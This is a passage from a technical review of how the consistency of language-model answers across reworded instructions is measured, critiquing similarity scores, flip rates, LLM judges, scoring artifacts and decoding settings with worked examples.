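- $O$ measures order. It comes from a statistic called Kendall's tau and, if there are no ties, equals the share of pairs of matched chunks that appear in the same order in both responses.
- $P$ measures whether matched chunks have similar positions, with extra emphasis on the beginning and end.
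- $N$ measures continuity, meaning whether chunks that are neighbors in one response are also neighbors in the other.
- $C$ measures how similar the matched chunks are in meaning.

Coherence is the average of the four, multiplied by the square of the last:

$$\text{Coh} = \frac{O + P + N + C}{4} \cdot C^2.$$

Jang and colleagues include the factor $C^2$ so that a shared arrangement counts for little when the content is unrelated.

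### From two responses to four

Four instruction styles produce four responses to each problem, which make six pairs. To calculate Cross-Response Similarity (CRS), the algorithm computes the three parts of RCScore for every pair and averages each part over the six pairs. The mean of the three averages is the overall value:

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{i<j} \text{RCScore}(R_i, R_j),$$

where $R_1, \dots, R_4$ are the four responses. Averaging over all problems gives one value for each model and benchmark, which on AIME summarizes 180 comparisons. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so a model can have a high CRS and get every problem wrong.

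The table applies a simplified form of Lexicality, with all words weighted equally, to the baker example.

| Pair | Cosine | ROUGE-L | Average | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, question | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | no |
| Statement, exclamation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| Statement, command | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 | yes |
| Question, exclamation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | no |
| Question, command | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | no |
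| Exclamation, command | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 | yes |

The average over the six pairs is 0.38, but the most similar pair by far has two different answers. The other parts of RCScore would hardly help detect this difference. A parser would presumably treat "25" and "35" alike, so Structurality would be 1 for this pair, and the content comes in the same order. A wrong number lowers ROUGE-L even less in longer responses. If two 200-word solutions differ only in their final number, their ROUGE-L is 0.995.

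Real responses can also differ in wording and still give the same answer. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) asked five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature 0. They counted how often all ten responses to a question had identical text and how often all ten gave the same answer. On a task about humorous changes to the names of bands and films, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 95.2% of the questions, but it never wrote the same text all ten times for any question. Since identical texts must contain identical answers, exact text matching can only understate how stable the answers are. A graded score such as RCScore can also overstate it, as the pair with 25 and 35 shows.

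### Comparing answers

Measures in the other family reduce each response to a label, such as its final number. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) defines two of the simplest. The consistency rate is the share of pairs of responses that agree, and the maximum consistency rate is the share of responses that give the most common answer. In the baker example, three of the four responses give 25, so the maximum consistency rate is 0.75. Three of the six pairs agree, so the consistency rate is only 0.50, because the one response that differs belongs to half of the pairs. Researchers also compute the share with the most common answer from repeated samples of one unchanged prompt, and then call it self-consistency.

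Neither rate depends on which answer is correct. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, propose a fuller set of measures, most of which do. They developed it for paraphrased problems, but it works equally well for instruction styles. Suppose the baker problem is the first of four in an invented benchmark, with these results:

| Problem | Statement | Question | Exclamation | Command |
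|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baker) | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Some measures compare the outcome for one reference wording, normally the benchmark's original, with the majority outcome across all wordings. Here the question is the reference wording.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
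|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Share of problems on which the reference outcome differs from the majority outcome | 2 of 4 |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Of the problems right under the reference, the share with a wrong majority | 1 of 2 |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Of the problems wrong under the reference, the share with a right majority | 1 of 2 |
| Non-determinism rate | Share of problems with at least two different outcomes | 2 of 4 |
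| Accuracy on at least one wording | Share of problems right under one or more wordings | 3 of 4 |
| Accuracy on every wording | Share of problems right under all wordings | 1 of 4 |

The model's accuracy is 50% under every style, so the Style Sensitivity Index is 0. Yet the outcome depends on style for half of the problems. The changes on problems 1 and 3 cancel out in the totals, so they show up only in measures that compare results problem by problem.

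The mismatch and flip rates also depend heavily on the choice of reference. If the statement replaces the question as the reference, the mismatch rate drops from 50% to zero, because the statement agrees with the majority on all four problems. A paraphrase study can use the benchmark's original wording as its reference, but there is no obvious choice among four instruction styles. The non-determinism rate avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reference.

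Measured consistency also depends on how finely the labels divide the answers. Suppose the four wrong answers to problem 4 are 12, 15, 18 and 20. They all have the same label if the only labels are "right" and "wrong", but if the numbers themselves are the labels, the non-determinism rate rises from 50% to 75%. Faghih and colleagues computed several of their measures of mathematical answers both ways, and found that the right/wrong labels missed some instability in the values. For factual questions, they used a third label for responses that don't attempt an answer, so a change from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as instability even though it leaves accuracy unchanged.

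Faghih and colleagues interpret accuracy on at least one wording as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows, and accuracy on every wording as what it knows reliably. Both measures depend on how many wordings are tested. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving a problem under each wording, it would be right at least once in 94% of cases with four wordings and 99.9% with ten. It would be right every time in 6% of cases with four wordings and 0.1% with ten. Results can therefore be compared fairly only when the number of wordings is the same. A gap between the two measures can also arise without any rewording. Atil and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times and found that Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of college mathematics questions correctly in at least one run, but only 3% in all ten. Faghih and colleagues avoid random sampling for this reason.

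### What a similarity score means without a baseline

An RCScore of 0.4 is hard to interpret because two unrelated texts can score well above 0. Jang and colleagues illustrate the measure by comparing a paragraph about the complexity of algorithms with six others. Three of these keep its sentences almost intact but switch the subject, for example to mathematical proofs. They score between 0.64 and 0.66, which Jang and colleagues label "High". The other three are unrelated and score "Low", but one of them, a short proof about infinite sets in topology, reaches 0.40. In the main experiment, 22 of the 40 average CRS values under beam search are below 0.40, although the four responses being compared come from one model and solve the same problem.

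Coherence is mainly responsible. It gives the three unrelated paragraphs between 0.73 and 0.80, whereas no model in the experiment averages more than 0.69 on any benchmark. The unrelated paragraphs score this high partly because squaring the semantic similarity $C$ penalizes them only slightly. Even with perfect order, position and continuity, a Coherence of 0.73 requires a $C$ of about 0.87, so they must have had at least that, and squaring 0.87 only lowers it to 0.76.

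BERTScore is known to give high similarity scores to unrelated texts. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) compared five small models' answers with people's replies to the same Reddit questions. Average scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%, but answers taken from other questions scored only one to three points lower. Krishnappa and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, as RCScore does, and recommend always reporting such a random baseline. For CRS, the equivalent would be the average similarity between a model's responses to different problems. When responses are sampled, CRS also needs a second baseline, the similarity between repeated responses to the same prompt, because these differ even when the style stays the same.

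### Response length

The unrelated paragraphs probably also score high on Coherence because they are short. They yield fewer chunks than a long solution, so there are fewer chances for the order to differ, and with only one matched chunk nothing can be out of order.

ROUGE-L is also low when one response is much longer than the other, even if the longer one contains everything in the shorter one. For example, if a 60-word explanation includes a 12-word response word for word, their ROUGE-L is 24/72, or 0.33.

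In the Reddit experiment, the prompt set a limit of fewer than 50 words for every model, but average lengths ranged from 12 to 33. One version of BERTScore seemed to separate the models, but the largest difference fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09 after Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore among other measures of repetition in news summaries, concludes that scores are not meaningfully comparable when text lengths differ, and that researchers should report lengths alongside scores. Jang and colleagues report no response lengths. The omission matters most when comparing benchmarks, because grade-school problems generally need shorter solutions than competition problems. A higher CRS on GSM8K than on AIME could partly reflect length, which would also affect a correlation between CRS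 and accuracy across benchmarks.

### Weights, thresholds and human judgment

Jang and colleagues weight the three parts of RCScore equally and acknowledge having no empirical basis for this. The choice probably matters less than the missing baseline. Under beam search, average Structurality ranges from 0.20 to 0.47 across models and benchmarks, Lexicality from 0.41 to 0.72, and Coherence from 0.25 to 0.48. These ranges are similarly wide, so no part dominates the differences in the total score. The parts overlap, however, because BERTScore contributes to both Structurality and Coherence, and TF-IDF to both Lexicality and Coherence.

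Measures that use similarity to classify responses as consistent or inconsistent depend much more on arbitrary choices. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) repeatedly asked models the same 40 cybersecurity questions and compared the responses using four measures, two that ignore the order of the text and two that depend on it. A pair of responses passes if enough of the four measures exceed a threshold. At the lowest thresholds, most models counted as consistent on the factual questions when one, two or three measures had to pass, but none did when all four had to. At the highest thresholds, no model counted as consistent. The measures also ranked models differently. GPT-4o mini scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the two that depend on order and lower on the other two.

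Patwardhan and colleagues also argue that accurate responses must be consistent, but that consistent responses can be inaccurate. The first claim is true of answers to a problem with a single solution but not of text, since the baker responses to the statement and the exclamation are both right and have a similarity of 0.25.

No one has checked RCScore against human judgment, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, but its components BERTScore and ROUGE have been tested this way. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, using ten responses to each of 100 prompts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.71 for BERTScore and 0.73 for ROUGE, where 1 would mean that a measure ranks all pairs in the same order as people do. Both did better on questions about a given story than on prompts from real users.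 For Gemma-2-9B, BERTScore's correlation was 0.82 on the story questions and 0.58 on the user prompts. These results suggest that both measures capture part of what people mean by similarity, but the responses averaged only about 53 tokens, and Wu and colleagues did not test long mathematical solutions.

RCScore also relies on English-language tools, and Jang and colleagues leave its use in other languages as an open question. One of its measures, ROUGE-L, would penalize rearrangements that leave the meaning unchanged in a language with freer word order. Even in English, a grammatical parser is poorly suited to lines such as "7 × 12 = 84", which make up much of a mathematical solution.

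### Who decides that two answers are the same?

Answer-level measures avoid most of these problems, but they require a decision about which answers are equivalent. Fixed rules often fail when a correct answer has an unexpected form, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a benchmark of such decisions. A standard rule-based program was right on only 66.95% of the easier half, and it failed mainly on algebraically equivalent answers. If one of the baker responses said "twenty-five", a program like this could record an answer flip when only the notation had changed.

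Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response matches the correct answer. This works very well when the answers are whole numbers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of test questions with official human error rates, compared a GPT-5 judge with fixed rules on 70,431 responses from which the rules could extract a number, and the two agreed on 99.31% of them. The researchers saw no systematic bias in the disagreements, but in 351 cases the judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected, while the reverse happened in only 132. Either the judge is slightly lenient or the rules sometimes extracted the wrong number. The comparison also leaves out the quarter of responses from which the rules could extract nothing, which are the responses that most need a judge.

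Judges perform this well only when they are given the correct answer. In the benchmark of equivalence decisions, withholding it reduced their accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points.

Deciding whether free-text responses mean the same thing is harder. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and two Qwen 2.5 judges scored 100 lists of five responses for how well the responses agreed in meaning. The judges gave exactly the experts' score for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. Zhao and colleagues also use a judge, GPT-4. They tell it to require an exact match when a task has a fixed answer, but to accept a similar meaning in tasks such as writing a title or summary. Their consistency rate averages over both kinds of task, so the mix of tasks affects a model's score.

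Paraphrase studies must decide whether two questions are equivalent, as well as whether two answers are. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and check that each asked for exactly the same information as the original. A second model then tested whether each version implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed both checks and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the benchmark. In the remaining pairs, a changed answer may not be an error by the model. Experiments that vary only the instruction style avoid this problem.

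## Is the instability real, or does it come from the scoring?

Scoring programs can miss correct answers that have an unexpected form. If one instruction leads to such answers more often than another, accuracy seems to depend on wording even though the model solves the same problems. In the news-sorting experiment, Llama 3-8B usually chose the same category under all the instructions, but a program that required usable JSON would have scored it at 15% or less with one of them.

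### How rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work came from the scoring. They tested four small open models and three models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the originals. On five of the benchmarks, they compared a conventional scoring method with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the correct answer to each question.

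For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable option as the answer, without using a written response. This works badly when a template leads the model to begin with something other than an option. One of the 12 templates asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The most likely first word is then presumably "I", and the probabilities of the options are a poor guide to what the model would go on to choose. For questions about stories, the conventional method counts the words that a response shares with the correct answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half the marks if the correct answer is "50 years".

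The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the conventional method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across the templates ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

The models' rankings also varied less from template to template. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order.

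| Benchmark | Conventional, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers. Adding three stronger models raises the correlation, probably because they beat the small ones under almost any template. Among the four similar models, the ranking on GPQA-Diamond still depends a good deal on the template.

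A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, where the conventional program simplifies expressions and recognizes equivalent ones, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. The problem is crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general. Newer models don't explain the improvement, because the judge also reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, from 14.1 points to 1.8.

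Crude scoring also affects large studies. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and gave them to 34 models. Accuracy fell, while the models' rankings stayed fairly stable. Their program took the most probable next token as the answer. Scored this way, Ministral-8B got 58% on the original ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 83% under the judge used by Hua and colleagues. Gemma-2-9B got about 90% in both studies. The question sets differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 25 points for one model and none for the other.

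Six of the 34 models, from at least three developers, also have nearly identical scores on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%. That would happen if the scoring program recorded the same option for every question. A model scored this way keeps the same accuracy under any paraphrase, which makes the rankings look more stable than they are.

### What remains with human graders

Hua and colleagues also drew a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, took one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had three students mark every answer right or wrong. The students' verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. The model's 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The average over the six benchmarks was 73%.

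Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. But on 27% of the questions, the model was right under at least one template and wrong under another, and rigid scoring can't explain this.

Both readings are partly right, because 12 templates give a model many chances to change. The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 between templates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, chance agreement is at least 50%, so a kappa of 0.81 means that two templates led to the same outcome on at least (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 91%, of the questions. Switching templates changes correctness on at most about 9% of questions, but over 12 templates the changes add up to 27%.

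The small standard deviation for Gemma-2-9B is compatible with this. If 14% of the 1,172 questions in the ARC-Challenge test set are unstable, that is about 164 questions. If each of them were a coin toss under every template, the number of correct answers among them would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{164}/2 \approx 6.4$, or 0.55% of the test set. The observed value was about 0.5%, so we would expect a steady total even with one question in seven unstable.

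Not all of this instability comes from wording. The multiple-choice templates also switch between letters and numbers for the options, and the MATH templates use different worked examples. The SimpleQA templates are closest to a change of instruction style, because they differ only in an opening sentence such as "Put your analytical lens on and dive into the inquiry below." With these templates, correctness was stable for 88% of the questions. But GPT-4.1-mini gets most of SimpleQA's hard factual questions wrong, and an answer that is wrong every time also counts as stable. Hua and colleagues also ran each template only once, so some changes could come from the rounding differences between runs that Yuan and colleagues measured.

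### Judges react to wording too

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so its verdicts might depend on how that prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, which judged material from 12 datasets. Each task had an original prompt and four rewordings, making 825 combinations of task, model and wording. In one rewording, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Human raters scored such pairs on whether they called for the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100. Some changed verdicts may therefore be legitimate, since a text can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

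When the judges ran the same prompt five times at a temperature near zero, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa was 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the results by task in its table average 0.40. The drop is large either way. Among the tasks, kappa was lowest for rating the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26) and highest for deciding whether the evidence supports an answer (0.69). It was 0.47 for comparing an answer with a known correct one, the task closest to what the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* does. Among individual models, kappa ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen 3 model to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B.

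This objection to Hua and colleagues is weaker than it seems. The judges in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* graded correctness from 1 to 5, and Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. The judge in the template experiment only had to decide whether two answers matched. It also used the same prompt for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so if the prompt made it lenient, it would have raised all 12 scores without creating or hiding differences between them. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge changed average accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than one point for every model.

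The wording of a judge's prompt matters more when the judge is used to rank models. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* ranked four models on their answers to questions about short passages, once with each of the five judge prompts. GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth. But the order never changed on one set of dialogues. Each ranking used only 100 examples. The researchers also don't report how far apart the models' scores were, and nearly tied models would change places easily.

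In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better response in each of ten pairs, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o mini's majority choice was the same under both prompts for eight pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same for seven.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that answers can change while scores stay steady. They gave 13 models the problems from four benchmarks, in the original wording and in several paraphrases (about eight per problem on GSM8K), and used greedy decoding. To avoid rigid scoring, they accepted a label for factual questions only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it, and for mathematics they treated equivalent numbers as the same answer.

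Average accuracy on the paraphrases was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3 points. Yet the majority outcome across all wordings differed from the original outcome on up to 23% of the problems. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how this is possible. "Lost" problems are ones the model got right in the original wording but not in most wordings, and "gained" problems are the reverse.

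| Model and benchmark | Problems | Right originally | Lost | Gained | Net change | All mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 385 | 65 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 1,040 | 398 | 45 | 46 | +1 | 145 |
| Qwen 3-0.6B, GSM8K | 938 | 588 | 94 | 72 | −22 | 166 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 970 | 912 | 17 | 13 | −4 | 30 |

Qwen 3-1.7B lost 22 of its 65 correct answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and gained 22 others, so its accuracy didn't change.

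On factual questions, mismatches include changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted". These changes account for 45 of the 89 mismatches for Qwen 3-1.7B, so its mismatch rate was 23% but correctness changed on 11% of the questions. The mathematics benchmarks have no "not attempted" label, so every mismatch there is a change between correct and incorrect. The mismatch rate was generally lower in larger models and in models that reasoned at length before answering.

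Faulty paraphrases seem to cause a third to a half of the strong models' mismatches on GSM8K, but very few of the weaker models'. Human reviewers judged 92.4% of the paraphrases they checked to be equivalent to the original. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the equivalent share rose to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate then fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Among the weaker models, Llama 3-8B's rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed just under 13%.

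Paraphrasing also lowers average accuracy. On GSM8K, it fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, although their accuracy on the original wording ranged from 63% to 95%. Such a uniform drop suggests a cause outside the individual models. Some paraphrases may have changed the correct answer, which would lower every model's score. The models may also have seen the published wording during training, which would give the original version an advantage.

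### When every rewording must succeed

The most alarming numbers come from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which uses a system called BenchDrift to reword benchmark problems automatically. One language model rewrites each problem, a second discards versions whose correct answer has changed, and a third judges the responses. The 32 kinds of rewriting include wording the problem politely, adding whitespace, telling the problem from a farmer's point of view, and breaking it into a series of questions. The researchers tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, at temperature 0.

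Microsoft's Phi-4 model solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved only 38.2% of them in every version, including the original, and 99.2% in at least one version.

The low figure doesn't require a model that often fails. Let $a$ be its accuracy on the original wording, $k$ the number of rewordings, and $q$ the chance that any one rewording breaks a correct answer. If the failures are independent, the share of problems solved in every version is

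$$a(1-q)^k.$$

BenchDrift produced an average of 20.2 valid rewordings per problem. With $a = 0.934$ and $k = 20.2$, a failure rate of $q = 4.3\%$ gives the reported 38.2%. At the same failure rate, the score would be 75% with five rewordings, 60% with ten and 10% with fifty.

The true failure rate is probably higher than 4.3%. That estimate uses 20.2 rewordings, the average across all three benchmarks, but GSM8K had fewer rewordings than the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. With 13 rewordings, a number Thakur and colleagues give elsewhere, the rate would be 6.6%. Failures also cluster on particular problems, so it takes a higher average rate for the same share of problems to fail at least once.

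The formula also reconciles two results that look very different. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly answered every version of 38.0% of the GSM8K problems here, but of 66.9% in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues. It scored about 94% on the original wording in both. Their experiment used about eight paraphrases per problem instead of twenty, and the implied failure rates per paraphrase are similar, at 4.4% here and 4.0% in theirs.

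A failure rate this low could come largely from bad rewordings. If 4% of rewordings changed the correct answer without the second model detecting the change, even a perfect solver would be marked correct on all twenty rewordings for only 44% of the problems. Nobody checked BenchDrift's rewordings by hand, and the automatic checks in the paraphrase study let through more than 4% faulty versions on GSM8K.

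One published example of an error attributed to rewording looks doubtful. The original problem states that one book is 5 mm less thick than another. A reworded version asks "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. The example is abridged, but if the full rewording also leaves out the 5 mm difference, the reply was correct. This kind of rewriting, which breaks a problem into smaller questions, was also the most damaging, turning 48.9% of correct answers into incorrect ones across all models and benchmarks.

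Adding whitespace broke 11.7%, and whitespace can hardly change the meaning of a problem, so faulty rewordings can't be the whole explanation. No run repeats the original prompt unchanged, so it is unclear how many answers flip because of rounding differences or inconsistent judging alone.

Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models in the three supporting roles. The ranking of the eight models by fragility stayed almost the same, but the average share of problems on which a correct answer broke fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. The researchers describe this drop of about 10 to 12 points as within their confidence intervals, but those extend no more than 4.4 points either way. Around a quarter of the measured effect therefore depends on which models generate, check and judge.

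At least one tested model, Qwen3-8B, probably did badly because of a fault in running or scoring it, such as cutting off its responses too early. It solved 48.0% of the original GSM8K problems here, but 93.2% in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues. It also failed a reworded problem that it can probably solve, which asks for the price of 4 apples at $3 and 2 oranges at $5.

### Why strong models seem to lose more

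Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. For each model and benchmark, they take the share of problems lost through rewording and subtract the share gained. This difference rises almost linearly with original accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across 24 model-benchmark pairs.

Most of that correlation is built into the calculation. A model that gets 93.4% of problems right can lose up to 93.4 points but gain no more than 6.6. A model at 9% can lose 9 points and gain 91. In general, let $s$ be the share of a model's right answers that break under at least one rewording, and $g$ the share of its wrong answers that at least one rewording corrects. Losses minus gains are then

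$$a s - (1-a) g = a(s+g) - g.$$

If $s$ and $g$ were the same for every model, this would be a straight line in $a$, and the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.98 therefore can't show that better models are more fragile.

The share of correct answers that at least one rewording turns wrong, $s$, is a better measure of fragility, and it gives the opposite result. On GSM8K, $s$ was 59% for Phi-4 and 94% for the much weaker Mistral-7B. On the hardest benchmark, where Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of the problems, its $s$ was 100%.

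### Do people change their answers too?

If people also respond differently to reworded instructions, some instability in models might be a normal effect of language. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this by giving five models and a group of paid participants the same reworded instructions. One task was to rate how offensive a text was, and the other was to name the emotion in a text. Ten people answered each item under each version of the instruction, and each person saw only one version per task. The models answered each item 100 times.

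The researchers measured how much the distribution of answers under each changed instruction differed from the distribution under the basic instruction, using a statistic that is 0 when the two are identical. People averaged 0.32 and models 0.22. But two groups of ten people will differ by chance even if they read the same instruction, so the human figure would be well above 0 even if the wording had no effect. On the offensiveness task, changing a single conjunction gave 0.31 for people and 0.03 to 0.10 for the models. A finer rating scale gave 0.35 for people and 0.35 to 0.57 for the models. The models' figures therefore depended much more on which change was made than the human figure did.

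However, five of the nine changes significantly shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and three of the nine shifted their emotion labels. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models, but reversing the label order still shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and typing errors in the labels shifted their emotion answers. Replacing the labels had the strongest effects on people, but this changes the available answers, not just the wording.

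These tasks were also subjective, and the design shows how a group's answers shifted, but not whether one person would answer differently. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* comes closer to testing rewording alone. Ten freelancers rated 650 items using the same reworded prompts as the model judges, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.40 for the models. The researchers say they normalized the human figure to a scale from 0 to 1 but give no formula. If they converted it from a scale of −1 to 1, the ordinary kappa would be 0.60, still above the models' average.

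## Do decoding settings make answers more stable?

Sampling can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, even when the wording stays the same. An experiment that runs each wording once can't separate this randomness from an effect of the wording, so the results in *RCScore* depend on the decoding settings.

### From probabilities to text

Suppose a model can begin its solution to the baker problem with one of four tokens. The table shows how common decoding settings change each token's probability, in percent, starting from invented values.

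| Setting | "7" | "The" | "First" | "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (unchanged) | 50.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68.5 | 24.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Temperature 2 | 37.9 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

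A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favors the most probable token. As $T$ approaches 0, that token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" means greedy decoding. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In this example, "7" and "The" add up to only 80%, which is less than $p$, so top-p also keeps "First" but drops "A".

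Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities. Suppose the first token has a 50% probability of being "7" and a 30% probability of being "The", and the best next token has a probability of 40% after "7" and 90% after "The". Greedy decoding picks "7" and produces a two-token text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Beam search with two beams also keeps "The" and finds a text with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Standard beam search involves no random draws.

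Jang and colleagues call one of their two settings beam search, but it was probably plain sampling. They describe it with three sampling settings (a temperature of 1.0, a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.9), give no number of beams, and attribute its occasional better scores to "sampling diversity". They also call the length limit max_new_tokens, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does, and that library's default is a single beam, which means no beam search. Some software can sample while keeping several beams, but chance would have affected the responses in that case too.

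### More similar text, but not always steadier accuracy

Cross-Response Similarity (CRS) was higher under greedy decoding for all ten models on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was for Qwen 2.5-7B on GSM8K, from 0.33 to 0.57, while Llama 3.3-70B rose from 0.44 to 0.67 there. In Jang and colleagues' results, each model's average CRS rose by 0.08 to 0.18, or 17% to 52%, although they report the increase as 7–13%.

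Accuracy didn't stabilize as much. The table compares CRS with the gap between each model's best and worst style, averaged over the ten models.

| Benchmark | CRS, sampling | CRS, greedy | Accuracy gap, sampling (points) | Accuracy gap, greedy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.37 | 0.48 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| MATH-500 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.37 | 0.46 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

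The gap shrank clearly only on GSM8K, mostly because the gaps for Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 5–7 points to less than 2. On MATH-500, the responses became much more alike, but the average gap stayed the same.

Results are also mixed for the Style Sensitivity Index, which combines the relative and absolute spread of accuracy across styles. Across all four benchmarks, the index is higher under greedy decoding than under sampling in 19 of 40 cases. Jang and colleagues note that three models have a higher index on AIME under greedy decoding: Qwen 2.5-3B, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. Their published values also show a small rise for Qwen 2.5-7B. These AIME increases are based on very few solved problems. Depending on the style, Qwen 2.5-3B solved one or two problems with sampling and one to four with greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1-8B, the best and worst styles were two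 problems apart under both settings.

### The missing control

*RCScore* contains no measurement of how much two random samples from the same instruction differ. Let $W$ be the average similarity between two responses to the same style, and $B$ the average similarity between responses to different styles. The effect of style on the text is then $W - B$, and CRS supplies only $B$. For Llama 3.3-70B on GSM8K, the four quantities are:

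| Decoding | Same style ($W$) | Different styles ($B$) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, if runs repeat exactly | 0.67 |
| Sampling | not measured | 0.44 |

If $W$ under sampling were 0.46, random draws would account for nearly all the differences between responses. If it were 0.80, style would lower similarity by 0.36, slightly more than the 0.33 under greedy decoding. The rise in similarity from 0.44 under sampling to 0.67 under greedy decoding is compatible with both values of $W$, so it doesn't establish that greedy decoding makes a model less sensitive to style.

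Repeated runs within each style would settle this. Sampling five responses to each problem in each of the four styles would give 40 same-style pairs and 150 different-style pairs per problem, all produced with the same settings. A few repeated greedy runs would show whether $W$ is 1 under greedy decoding.

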